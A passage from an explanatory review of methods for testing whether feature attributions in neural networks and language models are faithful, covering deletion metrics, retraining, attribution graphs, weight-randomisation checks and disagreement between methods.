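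They also ranked components inside the network, such as attention heads, which move information between tokens. Restoring only the top components raised the probability of the right word to over 140% of its normal value. The probability then fell as they restored the components that opposed the word. This fall counts against the method when it is scored by the area under the curve, although any ranking that correctly puts opposing components last would produce such a fall. Jantsch and colleagues partly blame errors in their own approximation.

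### Inputs the model never saw

Deleting features can create inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with grey squares or a sentence full of gaps. The score may then change because the input is strange rather than because the model lost the information in the deleted features.

Blanking out part of an input to test its attribution can reverse the measured sign, because the blank itself can change the score. Suppose an image patch lowers a classifier's score for a class by 0.1, but a blank patch anywhere lowers it by 0.2 because no training photograph contained one. Blanking the patch changes the score by +0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the patch appears to support the class it opposes.

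One remedy, known as ROAR, also deletes the top features from the training data and retrains the model. The new model is trained on inputs with gaps, but it isn't the model that needed explaining. If the original model used x and not its exact copy y, the retrained model can use y with no loss of accuracy, which makes x look unimportant.

Shilpika and colleagues avoid gaps by averaging over the tokens that could have stood in the same place. Their attribution for a prompt token is

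log [ P(reply | prompt) / P(reply | prompt with that token unknown) ]

Suppose two words fit the rest of the prompt equally well, and the reply has a probability of 0.6 with the actual word and 0.2 with the other. With the word unknown, the probability is 0.4, so the attribution is log(0.6/0.4) = +0.41. If the prompt had contained the other word, that word's attribution would have been −0.69. A positive attribution means the word makes the reply more likely than it is with the word unknown, and a negative one means it makes the reply less likely. The replacements are as natural as the model's own predictions. But a word that the rest of the prompt makes almost certain gets an attribution near zero, even if the model relies on it.

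### Keeping the same amount of text

Zhao and Shan proposed a softer form of deletion in 2024. Each token's embedding is kept with a probability equal to its attribution, so a token with a score of 0.8 is replaced by a vector of zeros in about one trial in five. Soft-NS measures how well the remaining tokens preserve the model's output. Soft-NC reverses the probabilities, so that high-scoring tokens tend to be removed, and measures how much the output changes.

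*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found that these metrics favour methods whose scores are high overall, because such methods keep more of the text. On film reviews, the average number of words kept ranged from 8 to 80, with random scores keeping the most. Random scores also got 0.132 on Soft-NS, while none of the six established methods got more than 0.089.

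Huang and Chan's corrected metrics, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, raise every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.01 average 0.41. To reach a target of 0.5, α must be ½, which gives 0.9 and 0.1. The ranking of the tokens doesn't change, and every method now keeps the same expected share of the text. They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

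With this correction, random scores came last on π-Soft-NS for both main models Huang and Chan tested. On π-Soft-NC, however, random scores averaged 0.779 on one model, ahead of three of the eight methods, and 0.499 on the other, where the best method reached only 0.520. Huang and Chan also report that methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. They can't tell whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the methods put the top tokens in the wrong order.

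Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, came first on π-Soft-NC for both models. But they tuned the number of layers it uses for each dataset and model, based on its results on these same metrics, while most of the other methods ran with default settings. On a standard insertion test, Grad-ELLM came seventh of the eight methods on both models. Huang and Chan explain that it spreads its scores over many tokens, so small errors easily change the tokens' order.

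Neither of the corrected metrics tests signs. Both use attributions as probabilities, which can't be negative, so an analyst has to convert negative attributions first, and Grad-ELLM sets them to zero. The metrics also measure the change in output with the Hellinger distance, which gives the size of the difference between two probability distributions but not its direction. So even if the metrics accepted negative scores, they couldn't test whether a token with a negative score made the reply less likely.

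### Carrying attributions through generated steps

When a language model works through a problem in writing, its answer depends on the prompt partly through the steps it has already written. ContextCite gave little credit to a birth year that had reached the answer by way of the model's own previous sentence. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with a method called CAGE:

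1. Attribute each sentence the model writes to all the earlier sentences, both in the prompt and in its own output.
2. Set negative attributions to zero, and scale the rest so that they add up to 1 for each generated sentence.
3. Pass the share of each generated sentence back to the sentences that it came from, until all of it reaches the prompt.

Suppose 0.3 of an answer's attribution goes to prompt sentence B and 0.7 goes to a step the model wrote. Of that step's own attribution, 0.8 goes to prompt sentence A and 0.2 goes to B. A then receives 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and B receives 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. A method that counts only direct influence would give A a score of 0.

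Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual practice of adding up direct influences. Their main comparison used five ways of computing the initial attributions, two models with 8 billion parameters, two datasets with 500 examples each, and two deletion metrics, for a total of 40 tests. In each test, they replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the sentences with the highest attributions, and tracked the probability of the original output. CAGE did better in all 40, with an average improvement of 11%. It also did better in two further sets of 40 tests, which added smaller models and arithmetic problems.

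The consistency is impressive, but the 40 tests are far from independent because they reuse the same models and texts. Some of the wins are also tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185. All the tests represent a missing sentence in the same way, and four of the five initial methods use the same token as their baseline. The results are good evidence that indirect influence matters for this kind of deletion, but they don't show that CAGE would win with more natural replacements.

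A separate test added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems and measured how many of the original sentences received roughly equal shares of the attribution. CAGE won 17 of 20 comparisons. The test is closer to testing plausibility, since it assumes that the model used every sentence a correct solution needs, and used them equally.

CAGE's scores are never negative, so these tests don't cover signs. Walker and Ewetz argue that negative values would repeatedly change sign along the paths and cancel real influences. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for scaling the scores. On 100 inputs, with initial attributions computed by deleting sentences, the area under one deletion curve was 0.186 for the full method (lower is better). Removing the scaling raised it to 0.212, and also allowing negative values raised it to 0.214. On a larger model, allowing negative values slightly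 improved this metric and worsened the other.

### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that changes the model instead of the input. The researchers replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back toward the input, and computed a new heatmap at each stage. If the heatmap barely changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

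Plain gradients changed as they should when the upper layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, still gave almost the same picture. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the absolute values still resembled the original heatmap, but the rank correlation of the signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

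This happens because gradient times input multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. A pixel with a value of zero gets an attribution of zero whatever the weights are, while a bright pixel tends to get a large attribution of either sign. The absolute values therefore still show the object's outline, and what the network learned shows up mainly in the signs. An analyst who looks only at absolute values could mistake that outline for an explanation of the network's output.

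Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task confounds the test. If the object is the only thing in the picture that any network could respond to, a random network's heatmap may resemble a trained network's even if the method is sound. They designed simple tasks without this problem and concluded that some of the original failures came from the tasks.

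Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) raised two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. First, uninformative heatmaps can score very well, because two images of random noise aren't similar to each other. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, and lower-layer units with large activations will probably still contribute strongly to the output. A faithful heatmap should therefore keep some of its original pattern, so the method with the lowest similarity isn't necessarily the best.

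These objections are reasons not to use the test to rank methods. They are a weaker defence of a heatmap that hardly changes when the output changes completely. The test can show that the signs depend on the weights, but not that they are right. Reversing the sign of every attribution, both before and after randomisation, would leave the correlation between the two heatmaps unchanged.

### When methods disagree

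A simpler check is to run several methods on the same prediction and compare the results. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2024) interviewed data scientists about what they regard as a disagreement, and 84% said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. The researchers used the answers to develop measures of whether two methods select the same top features, rank them in the same order and give them the same signs. They then applied the measures to six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients.

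The three rows of attributions for the loan applicant show that methods can agree on sign without agreeing on rank, and vice versa. Slopes and gradient times input give both features the same signs but rank them in opposite orders by size. Gradient times input and Shapley values rank the features in the same order but give the accounts different signs.

Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation in Krishna and colleagues' comparison was below 0.5 across six methods and four tasks. That figure doesn't measure how often the signs differed. In Higgs and colleagues' test on the Lorenz system, different kinds of attribution agreed more on signs than on sizes. The same may be true elsewhere, but a single simulated system is weak evidence for that.

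Krishna and colleagues also ran an online study of how data scientists resolve these conflicts, and they call for principled metrics to help. Existing metrics don't resolve these conflicts because they also disagree with one another, as *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* reports for tabular data. Similarly, Grad-ELLM ranks first on one metric and seventh on another.

Agreement between methods doesn't prove faithfulness either. On ReLU networks, gradient times input and the basic LRP rule always agree, and both miss a feature whose effect has saturated. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give the applicant's accounts a contribution of +6, although one more account would lower the score.

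*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement between a model's explanations as something developers can control during training. If training reduces disagreement by making the model closer to linear, the attributions may well become easier to trust. But an objective that rewards agreement would reward explanations just as much when they share an error. Sarpong and Commey also note that people can manipulate attributions to produce almost any heatmap while barely changing the prediction.

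### Agreement with valid interventions

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness by comparing an attribution with interventions instead of with other attributions. Their definition has two conditions:

- Agreement: the attributions predict the effects of a stated family of interventions to within a tolerance ξ.
- Validity: the model's training included the kinds of altered input, or altered internal state, that the interventions create.

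For an intervention that changes a logit by Δ, when the attributions predict a change of Δ̂, agreement requires

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

This tests the sign whenever the effect is larger than the tolerance. With a tolerance of ξ = 0.5, if masking a word lowers the logit by 2, the attributions must predict a fall of between 1.5 and 2.5. If masking it lowers the logit by only 0.3, attributions that predict a rise of 0.2 also pass.

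Whether an attribution counts as faithful depends on which interventions the test includes. The loan applicant's Shapley values predict that resetting the accounts changes the score by −6 and that resetting the missed payment changes it by +2. The true effects are −4 and +4, so both predictions have the right sign but are off by 2. The predicted effect of resetting both, −4, is exactly right.

The validity condition addresses the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Madsen and colleagues built a language model, Steerling-8B, that learns by restoring masked words, so a prompt with a masked word resembles its training data. Most language models are not trained this way, so for them a mask or a vector of zeros would fail the condition even if the attributions predicted its effect well.

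Madsen and colleagues define an input token's attribution as the observed change in the logit when a mask replaces that token. For single masks, the predicted and measured effects therefore agree by definition. Agreement becomes a real test of faithfulness when the interventions mask several words together, or when a faster method estimates the effects without running the model on each altered prompt.

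Jantsch and colleagues made the second kind of comparison for a model's internal components and tested signs directly. They attributed the output of Llama 3.1 8B to its 1,024 attention heads, using 200 examples of a task in which the model must name the right person. They measured each head's effect by activation patching, which overwrites a head's activity and records how the output changes. Among the heads with a real effect, the attribution and the measured effect always had the same sign, and their rank correlation was 0.905. Over all the heads, the correlation was only 0.39, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise.

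This is much stronger evidence about signs than a deletion curve, although how demanding the test was depends on how many of the effective heads lowered the score. The test also covered only one task, and it examined the model's internal parts rather than its inputs. For features inside GPT-2, Xie and Al-Moubayed found almost no relation between the averaged attributions and the direction of the effects, so a good result for one method and one kind of component doesn't carry over to others.
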